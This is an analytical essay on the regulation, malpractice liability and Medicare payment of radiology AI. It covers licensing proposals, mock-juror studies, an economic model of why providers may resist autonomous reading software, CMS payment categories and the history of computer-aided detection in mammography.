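The class depends on what the company sells the software to do, so a detection tool would stay in the same class even if it came to outperform every radiologist. To sell it as a substitute for a radiologist's reading, the company would have to apply again, with evidence that the software is safe on its own. The FDA accepted such evidence for the eye-screening system IDx-DR. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is now considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, and that the device makers' trade group wants it to keep the current one.

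State licensing laws determine who may sign a report by reserving diagnosis for qualified people. FDA clearance doesn't change this, because the FDA regulates products rather than medical practice. For mammograms, a federal law also sets the interpreting doctor's qualifications.

Some campaigners want US states to license AI itself. The Cicero Institute, a policy group set up by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, published a new version of its model bill in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the bill would let a state license a company to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI with no human supervising each case. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. It would get a full licence once its AI performed at least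 as well as a reasonably prudent human. Until then, patients would be relying on AI that no one had shown to meet that standard. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed.

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician. *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which it published after its November meeting, gives the answer "Not AI". But according to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA accepts in the governance framework it issued on October 13 that an AI system could earn authorisation to work "in a defined clinical capacity" by showing good evidence and continuing to perform well. Reporting clearly normal chest X-rays might qualify as such a capacity.

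Even if a state passed the Cicero bill, Medicare's payment rules would still apply. Medicare pays the professional component for a doctor's interpretation and written report, and it generally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency-room X-ray, as Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026) note in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*. If software wrote the final report by itself, the practice would have no doctor's interpretation to bill for and could lose the whole fee. Medicare can make exceptions, as it has for the autonomous eye test.

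The European Union has moved faster on devices, and companies there already hold CE marks for software that reports some normal chest X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. But national rules and screening guidelines still determine whether a doctor must look at the images. Payment is less of an obstacle in some countries. Danish public hospitals, for example, pay doctors a salary, so radiologists lose no fee when software takes over a reading.

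### When the doctor and the software disagree

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed in it and so caused the injury. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the care was reasonable, after hearing from experts each side hired. German courts rely more on independent experts the court appoints, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

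In most American states, the doctor or hospital using an AI tool is the liable party, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner (2026) in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*. Vendor contracts can reinforce this. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, Bettelheim reports. Courts in the UK and Ireland also seemed reluctant to hold developers liable as of 2020, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*. This probably gives vendors their own reason to sell assistive tools, because much of the risk falls on the doctor who makes the decision. They would lose that protection if they sold an autonomous product.

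A doctor can face legal risk either by following an AI's wrong advice or by overruling its correct advice. Legal scholars first worried about doctors who follow the advice. In 2019 Price and colleagues argued that malpractice law favours the usual standard of care, so a doctor who departed from it because of an AI would be taking a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli and colleagues have now repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors.

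Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues report these averages:

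| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups rated the doctor who accepted standard advice higher than the one who rejected it. When the advice was unusual, they rated the two about equally. The test for equality was loose, since it allowed differences of up to about 0.8 points, more than the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose. But the measured differences were small, so following unusual AI advice looks less risky than Price and colleagues feared. The result applies only partly to radiology, because a drug has a standard dose that anyone can look up, while a scan has no standard answer until somebody reads it.

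Overruling the AI looks riskier, judging by a study that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). They gave more than 1,300 people an account of one of two malpractice cases (Brown University, 2025, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

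When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the case of a bleed, and 78.7% in the case of a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Bernstein warns that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist if they had learned how often the AI was wrong, so a defence lawyer would want to tell them the error rate.

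Jurors need that information because the cases that reach court are a misleading sample of the AI's work. Patients sue when a doctor overruled an AI that was right, but not when a radiologist correctly dismissed a false alarm, and there can be many false alarms. On the disputed X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial, a radiologist who followed up every nodule the software marked to avoid being sued would have investigated more than four false alarms for every real nodule. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which would lead to extra scans.

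Radiologists trust the software much less than jurors seem to. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and used AI to detect brain bleeds. About half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two trusted it when it disagreed. Such distrust can be justified. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bones, which look unusual and are probably hard for the software. A majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and the majority was right on 76 of them. But a lone radiologist who disagrees with the AI has much less reason for confidence than five or more who all disagree with it.

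In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team also tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by reviewing a scan twice. The 282 participants read about another missed finding. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second look would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

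A second look takes time, though, and saving time was the main reason to buy the AI. If AI cuts a three-minute read by 30 seconds, a second look that takes 30 seconds uses up the whole saving. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably want the second look while its finance department wants to skip it.

These experiments measure what people think after reading a short story, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and argue with each other. Few courts have yet ruled on AI in radiology. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that AI may become part of the normal standard of care. If it does, a doctor who doesn't use it could be negligent for that reason alone, and hospitals would have to pay for both the software and the doctor.

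### Who should carry the risk

The AMA wants to move some of this liability away from doctors. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AMA's brief of October 29, 2026 proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the design of the software, hospitals for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms under which one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses.

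In November the AMA went further and asked for laws to shield doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harm caused by the product's errors.

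The argument about information is strong, because a radiologist can't inspect the training data and may not even know that the vendor has updated the model. But the AMA also says that doctors should verify what AI produces, and a doctor who is immune from liability has less reason to do so carefully. Immunity that covered only errors a careful doctor could not have caught would avoid most of this problem, but it would be harder to apply in court because the two sides would argue over which errors those were.

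*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of radiologists expected to be held legally responsible for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

If liability moved to vendors, they would have to buy insurance and would probably pass the cost on in their licence fees. The move might also make it easier to drop the doctor's review, since one of its functions at present is to give the patient someone to sue. The AMA wants both less liability for doctors and a doctor overseeing the AI, so achieving the first aim might undermine the second.

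The company Doctronic is trying out AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has obtained malpractice insurance, Tanner reports. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability, and took the insurance as a sign that more technology companies may accept part of the risk. Doctors objected at the AMA's June meeting. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, said that renewing drugs for conditions such as diabetes or depression was not merely administrative, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026).

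She has a point, because a patient's condition may have changed since a doctor chose the drug. Still, renewing a prescription is a much simpler decision than reading a scan, since a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so a successful test in Utah would be only weak evidence that software can read scans alone. It would be more informative about insurance, because an insurer covering this kind of work has to price the software's mistakes.

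### A model of support that turns into opposition

Radiologists' professional societies have tried to influence these rules. In June 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA after a public workshop on AI in imaging. They supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets images without a doctor's confirmation. They also objected to software that identifies normal scans so that radiologists don't have to review them, and argued that AI's performance could be uncertain or vary between sites.

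That safety argument is reasonable, but the distinction it makes also separates AI that leaves radiologists' fees intact from AI that removes them. Fooken and colleagues, three economists in Australia, modelled what would happen if fees mattered, but they don't claim to know anyone's motives.

In the model, a review is a doctor's paid interpretation and report, and a provider is a practice that bills for reviews. The provider's average gain per case from using AI, compared with care without it, is

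s(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ)

- **q** is the AI's capability, measured against the difficulty of a typical report.
- **Φ** is the cumulative normal distribution, the running total under a bell curve. Φ(q) is the share of reports that the AI can help with, which is half of them when q is 0.
- **δ** is the extra capability the AI needs to replace a report rather than help with it. Φ(q − δ) is therefore the share of reports that it could handle without a doctor.
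- **b** is the saving the provider keeps on each report that the AI can help with.
- **e** is the number of paid reviews per case that would disappear if the AI could handle every report alone.
- **θ** is the provider's margin on a review, meaning the fee minus what the doctor's time is worth in its next best use.

The first term is the money the provider saves, and the second is the income it loses. In the researchers' example, the fee is 1 and the doctor's time is worth 1/2, so θ = 1/2. The other values are b = 1/4, e = 1 and δ = 1, which give:

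| Capability q | AI can help with | AI can replace | Saving | Lost income | Gain s(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | 0.040 | 0.011 | +0.028 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | 0.106 | 0.058 | +0.048 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 0.244 | 0.421 | −0.176 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.500 | −0.250 |

At first, nearly all of the improvement in AI helps with reports that a doctor still signs and bills for. The provider's gain peaks when a small further improvement would save as much as the provider loses from fewer reviews. This happens at q = δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ = 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Beyond that point the gain shrinks, and it becomes a loss at a q of about 0.69. With the $45 fee from the earlier invented example, the provider would gain about $2 per case at the peak and eventually lose about $11.

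The provider opposes AI only if θe is greater than b, meaning that the income at stake exceeds the most AI can save. AI that takes measurements on X-rays saves time and removes few reviews, so providers are likely to keep supporting it. Software that reports normal scans by itself removes many reviews, so providers are likely to oppose it much earlier. The 2020 letter fits this pattern.

### Why better AI can widen the gap

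A payer, such as Medicare or an insurer, decides what share of cases to cover with AI. The best share for patients is the point at which covering one more case would bring them no further benefit after costs. But providers influence the payer through lobbying and seats on advisory bodies, so it also gives weight to their gains and losses. In the model, it stops where

value to patients of one more case = −s(q)/λ

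λ is the weight the payer puts on patients relative to providers, 3/4 in the example. When the provider gains from AI, the right-hand side is negative and the payer covers more cases than patients would want. When the provider loses from AI, the payer stops before covering every case that would benefit patients. As the AI improves, s(q) keeps falling, so the benefit patients miss on the next case keeps growing.

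The researchers' parameters give these shares of cases with AI:

| Capability q | Best for patients | What the payer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 44% | 48% |
| 1 | 48% | 46% |
| 2 | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 55% | 39% |
| Very high | 63% | 46% |

As the AI's capability rises from q = 1 to q = 3, the payer uses it less. Use recovers at very high capability because the benefit to patients keeps rising after most of the provider's loss has happened, but the gap never closes.

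That table assumes that an independent body sets the number of AI cases a doctor must review at the level best for patients. If the payer also sets this number, providers can push for more reviews than patients would choose to pay for. The excess is θ/(λc) per case, where c measures how quickly patients lose out as the number of reviews moves away from the best level. With c = 4, the excess is one-sixth of a review per case. At q = 2, patients would want a doctor to review about 16% of the cases that AI handles, and the payer would require 33%.

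The unnecessary reviews restore some of the provider's lost income, so it resists AI less. At q = 2, the share of cases with AI rises from 40% to 43%. A payer might therefore accept a review requirement to get AI into use at all. In this example, however, patients lose more than twice as much as they would with fewer reviews and slightly less AI. Fooken and colleagues find that accepting unnecessary reviews to increase AI use can benefit patients only when AI would otherwise be used in less than half of the cases where it should be.

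The model treats the practice and its doctors as one business, which is often wrong. If a hospital keeps the savings while the radiologists lose the fees, the radiologists' opposition starts at q = 0.07 instead of 0.69. A fixed payment per case reverses the incentive, because a review takes the provider's time and brings in no extra money. Providers would then push for too few reviews, which would endanger patients.

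### Does the review protect patients?

A rival explanation is that doctors must review AI results because the AI makes mistakes, and there is good evidence for this. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers an arrangement in which nobody reads the mammograms that AI rules out as normal. Among 85,220 such mammograms, there were 223 cancers. Radiologists had caught 141 of them and, like the AI, missed the other 82.

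The AI also kept in the reading queue 66 cancers that radiologists had originally missed. Radiologists might find some of these if they had fewer scans to read and could give each more attention. If they found between 10% and 70%, dropping the review would still miss 95 to 134 more cancers overall, or one for every 640 to 900 unread mammograms. At £25.11 per reading, the figure used in the British cost model, the review costs roughly £16,000 to £22,500 for each additional cancer it finds. Many patients would probably consider that worth paying.

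With other software, the same review finds far fewer cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists found only about one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. At the same price per reading, each of those cancers cost nearly £150,000 to find. The two studies differ in their software, thresholds and patients, so they can't be compared precisely. But they suggest that patient safety justifies a review requirement much more for some tools and settings than for others, and a blanket rule that a doctor must read everything doesn't account for that difference.

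A review protects patients only if the doctor improves the result, and Agarwal's experiment gives reason to doubt that this always happens. American radiologists took up an older technology, computer-aided detection for mammograms, after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, but large studies later found that it didn't make them more accurate. The model predicts such adoption when a tool leaves the doctor's fee intact, although over-optimism about a new technology could also explain it.

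Safety and professional influence can both explain why a doctor must review the result. Fooken and colleagues include the safety value of reviews in the number that is best for patients, and claim only that influence raises the number further. Research on other professions makes that plausible. They cite evidence that physician groups' political spending affects state laws on what other clinicians may do, and that prices fell when states relaxed restrictions on nurse practitioners. Another study they cite found no evidence of more deaths or complications when nurse anaesthetists worked without a doctor's supervision. This shows that a supervision rule can outlast its safety purpose, but it doesn't show that the review requirement for AI has done so, because software and nurses fail in different ways.

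In June 2026 the AMA opposed using AI as a substitute for a doctor's review when an insurer decides whether to cover treatment. This is some evidence against a purely financial motive, because the doctors who do those reviews work for the insurer and practising doctors earn no fee from them. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because practising doctors have an interest in getting their treatments approved.

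Comparing ways of paying doctors is a better test of whether fees, as well as safety, explain the review requirement. If safety explains it, the requirement should relax as the software improves. If fees matter too, resistance to autonomous AI should be stronger where doctors are paid per reading than where they are salaried, even for the same software. Europe's earlier move to autonomous reading and single-reader screening is consistent with the second prediction. But European programmes also had a second reader they could spare and a shortage of radiologists, and either could explain the earlier move. Nobody has yet compared places that differ only in how they pay doctors.

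The model uses illustrative numbers rather than data, and nobody can say where today's AI falls on the q scale. It assumes that fees stay fixed while the AI improves and that providers make the same average gain on every type of case. If more complex cases need more capable AI, and AI use spreads to those cases quickly enough, the gap can narrow instead of widening.

The shortage of radiologists is a bigger problem for applying the model now. A radiologist with a long queue can replace a lost reading with another at a similar fee, so the margin θ is close to zero. In the example, the provider never turns against AI if θ is below 1/4, however good the software becomes. American radiologists currently have plenty of scans waiting, so under the model they have less reason to resist autonomous AI than its main example suggests, unless AI clears the queue.

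## How payers pay for AI, and what happens to the saved time

Whether a practice gains or loses by using AI depends partly on whether payers add a fee for the software and whether they cut the fee for the reading it shortens. In the earlier invented example, Medicare pays $45 for a reading. If it adds $20 for AI and leaves the reading fee alone, it pays $65 for the same scan, however much time the radiologist saves. Medicare would save money on that scan only if it cut the reading fee by more than $20.

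### Billing codes, and why most detection tools earn nothing

American doctors and hospitals bill with CPT codes, which the AMA owns and updates every year. A company that wants insurers to pay for its software usually needs a code first, and the category of the code matters a great deal:

- **Category I** is for services in wide use with published evidence behind them. Medicare normally gives these codes RVUs, and so a national fee.
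- **Category III** is for emerging services. These codes are temporary and exist mainly to track use. They have no RVUs, so each insurer or regional Medicare contractor decides whether to pay and how much.

Ten of the new CPT codes for 2027 are for AI, according to *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes* (Twenter, 2026). The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025 alone. Competing products can share a code, so the shortage of codes is smaller than it looks, but most devices probably still have no code of their own.

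The heart-artery software that dominates the claims studies received a Category I billing code in 2024. Medicare has been paying hospitals roughly $1,000 for each analysis, more than it pays for the CT scan itself. The software measures blood flow, which a radiologist can't judge by eye. The older way to measure it is to thread a wire into the patient's artery. Medicare is therefore paying for a measurement that the scan fee doesn't cover.

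A tool that circles a lung nodule is different. Medicare already pays the radiologist to look for nodules, so it treats the tool as a cost of reading the scan, like a better monitor. In hospital outpatient care this is called packaging, where one payment covers the main service and whatever supports it. This is reasonable as far as time goes, because a practice can recover the cost of a tool that makes its radiologists faster by reading more scans, and Medicare has little reason to pay for one that doesn't.

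### Add-on payments for inpatients

A hospital normally earns nothing extra for using AI on a Medicare inpatient, because Medicare fixes the payment for the stay in advance. The exception is an add-on payment for new technology. From October 1, 2026, hospitals can claim one for an Aidoc tool that flags suspected urgent findings on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, and the add-on is due to last three years, according to AuntMinnie's *CMS approves Medicare add-on payment for Aidoc CT triage AI*. The maximum is $137.53 per case in fiscal 2027, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. In 2020, hospitals could claim up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's stroke software, the first AI tool to get such an add-on.

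CMS set the maximum add-on at $137.53 per case, which is 65% of the tool's average cost and implies a cost of about $212. Medicare pays 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the hospital's loss on the stay, whichever is smaller. If the fixed payment is $12,000, the add-on is zero for a stay that costs the hospital $11,500, $65 for one that costs $12,100, and the full $137.53 for one that costs $15,000.

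The rules were written for things like implants, which have a price per patient. Hospitals often buy software by subscription, so the cost per patient depends on how much they use it. At a hypothetical price of $200,000 a year, a hospital that uses the tool on 1,000 inpatients spends $200 on each, and one that uses it on 10,000 spends $20. The second hospital could collect more than it spent. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, CMS recognises that subscription software may differ from a discrete item, and it asked for advice on how to calculate a cost per case.

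Triage mostly changes which scan a radiologist reads first, so this add-on pays for patients to get urgent results sooner. It has little to do with saving labour, and Medicare's other fees do not fall in return.

Companies will find it harder to qualify later AI tools for add-on payments. Until now, if a device had a special FDA designation, its maker had to show only that it was costly, because CMS took the designation as a sign that the device was new and substantially improved care. The California Hospital Association (2026) reports that CMS is ending that route, starting with applications for fiscal 2028. Companies will then need evidence of clinical improvement, which very few imaging tools have.

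### Software as a Medical Service

Outpatient payment is changing more. On July 2, 2026, CMS proposed outpatient rules that would affect about 3,500 hospitals, according to its *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026). The proposal includes a category called Software as a Medical Service (SaMS) for software that supports clinical decisions by analysing patient data with an algorithm. The category excludes billing software, patient-record systems and other ordinary hospital IT. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) lists examples including automated analysis of retinal images, the heart-artery software, measurements from brain MRI scans, fracture-risk estimates and maps of likely prostate cancer.

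CMS normally bases Medicare prices on staff time, equipment, supplies and rooms. It sorts outpatient services into groups with similar clinical features and costs, and pays the same rate for every service in a group. Software fits badly into these groups because most of its cost is in development, and analysing one more scan costs almost nothing.

The proposal puts off solving this problem. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, explains that CMS would classify 36 billing codes as SaMS and move 21 of them from the ordinary groups to "new technology" groups, which are price bands. For example, CMS pays about $950 for a service in the $901 to $1,000 band. CMS would choose the band closest to what it paid for each service in 2026.

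The other 15 codes would stay where they were. Some were already in new technology groups. Medicare pays separately for some only in certain circumstances and doesn't pay separately for others at all, so a tool can be on the SaMS list without receiving separate payment. CMS also proposed to take 10 codes for algorithms that analyse laboratory results off the laboratory fee schedule and pay for them the same way as imaging software.

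CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3, according to *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026). Medicare recognised SaMS for payment that month, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), but officials are still asking the industry how to value some AI services. The code counts and price bands above come from the July proposal, so the final list may differ.

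Carrying over the 2026 prices avoids sudden cuts that might make hospitals drop a useful tool. But it also keeps prices that reflect neither what an extra analysis costs the vendor nor how much it helps the patient. Outpatient rates depend on the costs that hospitals report, so a vendor that charges more can eventually raise what Medicare pays. CMS is also worried about "per-click" contracts, in which the hospital pays the vendor for each use. The vendor then earns more from every analysis, whether or not the patient needed it.

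In the proposal, CMS planned to pay in full for every SaMS analysis on a claim, but asked whether to discount the second and later ones, as it does for many procedures. The answer could matter more than the list of codes. Two analyses at $950 each would cost $1,900 without a discount, and $1,425 if the second were paid at half. The difference would grow as models like RADAR, which checks one CT scan for 146 conditions, replace software that detects a single finding. Few of those checks are likely to get their own codes, but even five or six full fees for one run of the software would be very hard to justify.

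### When the reading gets shorter and the fee stays

Medicare pays no separate fee for most imaging AI, so the effect of AI on Medicare's costs depends on what happens to the fee for reading the scan. A committee of doctors convened by the AMA supplies most of the time and effort estimates behind the work RVUs, which help set that fee. When a code comes up for review, the relevant specialty society surveys its members about a typical case, the committee recommends a value, and CMS usually accepts it. The law requires a review at least every five years, but CMS examines only some codes each time, and many go more than a decade without a new survey.

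This process would probably be slow to reflect time savings from AI. Most American radiologists don't use AI routinely, so the typical survey respondent would read images without it. Respondents also know that a shorter time estimate could lower their fees. If AI did eventually reduce the estimate, the lower fee would also apply to practices that had never bought the software.

In 2026, CMS tried a blunter method that needs no survey. It cut the work RVUs of most services that doctors don't bill by time, including most imaging, by 2.5%. CMS reasoned that doctors get faster at a service as they gain experience, technology advances and operations improve. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), CMS reached 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, which tracks the costs of running a medical practice. The exemptions include office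 visits, behavioural health, maternity packages, telehealth services and services new in 2026.

AI falls under "technology advances", but the size of the cut comes from a productivity figure for the whole American economy, not from any measure of AI's effects. A surgeon whose operation involves no AI gets the same 2.5% reduction as a radiologist with an AI drafting tool.

The efficiency cut is also small compared with the time some AI tools save. Suppose the doctor's work accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5 RVUs in the $45 reading, or $30. The efficiency cut lowers that payment by 75 cents. If Medicare instead lowered it by 15.5%, the share of time that Northwestern's drafts saved on X-rays, the payment would fall by $4.65. The 75-cent cut also applies to radiologists who don't use AI and so haven't saved any time.

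Other changes to the formula can easily hide an adjustment of this size. Congress gave doctors a one-year increase of 2.5% for 2026. When it ends, the conversion factor falls from $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent, in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. Radiologists will notice the drop in their fees, but AI isn't the reason for it.

Even a well-targeted cut to reading fees wouldn't save Medicare much by itself. When revised RVUs would change total spending by more than a small amount, the law requires CMS to offset the change by adjusting the conversion factor. If readings lose RVUs, Medicare pays slightly more for every other service. The saving from faster reading would go to family doctors and surgeons, and taxpayers would get it only if Congress let total spending fall.

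CMS has other ways to avoid paying twice for the same work. From 2027, when a doctor sees a patient for an office visit and does a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two because the work overlaps, according to CMS's announcement of the 2027 fees. CMS could apply the same reasoning to a scan that comes with both an AI fee and a full reading fee. Without such a rule, Medicare could pay for the software and keep paying for the labour it replaced.

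### Computer-aided detection in mammography

An earlier generation of this software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, usually after the radiologist had taken a first look. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

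CAD was already spreading when researchers found out how well it worked in ordinary clinics. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had started using CAD. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Sensitivity seemed to improve slightly, but this could have been chance.

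In 2015, Lehman and colleagues published a larger study of more than 600,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD, and those who used it only some of the time missed more cancers when they used it. These results weaken the objection that CAD had done poorly earlier because the software was new and radiologists were still learning to use it. By 2015, CAD was costing the United States over $400 million a year.

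In 2017, Medicare folded the separate fee for CAD into its payment for the mammogram, about 16 years after it began paying the fee. No insurer got a cheaper reading, because CAD supplemented the radiologist's work rather than replacing it. The extra biopsies also added to costs.

This history is useful mainly as evidence about payment. A fee for each use gave clinics a reason to use CAD, and most of them started years before anyone knew whether it helped. CAD never had a result like that of the Swedish screening trial, so its history is poor evidence that today's software doesn't work.

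### The case for paying

Device makers worry about the opposite mistake, in which good software goes unused because nobody pays for it. Their trade group, AdvaMed, asks for a formal way to pay for algorithm-based services in hospital outpatient care in *Final CMS Hospital Outpatient Payment Rule Contains Significant Improvement for Patient Access*, a statement on an earlier year's rule. Bettelheim reports that hospitals have also complained to the government that Medicare's payment policies are too narrow to cover all the AI-enabled equipment available. Bettelheim also cites the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, as arguing that this has pushed health systems towards administrative AI, which brings more reliable financial returns.

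Both groups would receive the money, but the pattern of adoption partly supports their position. Imaging managers name cost as a barrier more often than anything else, and the heart-artery software, which has a generous fee, accounts for most of the billed use.

The argument is strongest for software whose benefits go to someone other than the buyer. Suppose a program detects thinning bones on a CT scan that a doctor ordered for a cough. The radiology department pays for the software and spends time on the finding. If treatment prevents a broken hip six years later, the patient and the insurer benefit, but the department gets nothing. It has no financial reason to buy the program, even if the program is well worth its price to the health system as a whole.

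The case for a separate fee is much weaker when software saves the buyer's own time. Radiotherapy departments adopted AI outlining without a separate fee because it saved their staff hours of drawing. If a vendor says that its tool saves radiologists a quarter of their day and also that hospitals can't afford it without a Medicare fee, one of those claims is probably exaggerated.

### Fee-for-service, capitation and fixed budgets

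The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), where Pearson works, thinks both dangers are real and each usual way of paying leads to one of them. PHTI published *Payment for Clinical AI* in July 2026, after a workshop in May with people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. They used the treatment of high blood pressure as their main example.

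Under fee-for-service, PHTI expects AI to raise spending because doctors can fit in more visits at the same fee. Autonomous software could raise it further by delivering billable care around the clock at almost no extra cost. "Short term, AI is going to be inflationary," Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, told an industry conference in September. He said AI will make existing billing systems work better, though he thinks later savings will make up for the increase (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

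Fee-for-service payment can also discourage the use of AI that would save the most. A clinician at the workshop complained that assistive AI "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who could spend that time on billable visits. Software that makes a visit unnecessary is even worse for the clinic, which loses the fee.

Capitation ought to solve this, since the clinic keeps whatever it saves. PHTI argues that in practice the incentive is too weak, partly because most clinics deal with several insurers that pay in different ways. Take a clinic with 1,000 patients, and software that saves each of them one visit a year. A visit costs the clinic $70 to provide, and fee-for-service insurers pay $100 for it (all invented figures). If 20% of the patients are on capitation:

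- The clinic saves $70 on each of the 200 capitated patients, or $14,000.
- It loses $30 of profit on each of the other 800, or $24,000.
- It is $10,000 worse off, before paying for the software.

With these numbers, the software becomes profitable for the clinic only when more than 30% of patients are on capitation, and including the licence fee would raise that threshold. The clinic could earn more if new patients filled the empty appointments, but its fee-for-service insurers would then pay for as many visits as before.

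Another reason PHTI gives is that the clinic has to pay for licences, retraining and new procedures up front, while the savings come later and may go partly to someone else. It is also hard to show which tool produced the savings. As evidence, PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for holding down total spending. Only a third had adopted digital technology for treating opioid addiction, and they used it alongside ordinary care rather than in place of it. The reasons for not adopting an addiction app may have little to do with the reasons for not adopting imaging AI. PHTI's case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, backed by unnamed people in the industry. It is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effects are.

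Public hospitals with fixed budgets and salaried doctors avoid some of these problems. Suppose AI costs $1 per scan and lets a radiologist read 110 scans a day where 100 was the limit before:

| | $45 per scan | Fixed budget of $4,500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Payer spends without AI | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Payer spends with AI | $4,950 | $4,500 |
| Payer's spending per scan with AI | $45 | about $41 |
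| Where the $110 for the AI comes from | The practice's extra income of $450 | Something else in the budget |

The fixed budget makes each scan cheaper without anyone revising a fee, but total spending falls only if managers leave posts empty or the government gives the hospital less money. The Stockholm hospital, for example, used much of its saved reading time to shorten waits.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of this arrangement. A practice paid per scan can buy the software out of its new income, but a public hospital has to take the money from something else. That may be why English hospitals needed a national grant to start using AI. Salaried radiologists also have less to gain from reading faster.

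### Paying for outcomes

PHTI would rather have payers reward results, with prices that start high enough to attract early users and then fall as use grows and costs drop. It acknowledges that if the price falls too soon, providers may avoid the technology or move to services that pay better. Payers would also have to keep revising the price, which Medicare has found difficult with ordinary readings.

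In November 2026, CMS published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI, which Bettelheim describes. It proposes judging AI by whether it is "better than today", meaning better than the care patients currently get, with its delays and errors. It also proposes tying payment to outcomes for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and working with states to test new payment methods in Medicaid. CMS wouldn't require anyone to use AI. It would start with lower-risk uses and allow the software more autonomy if the evidence supported it.

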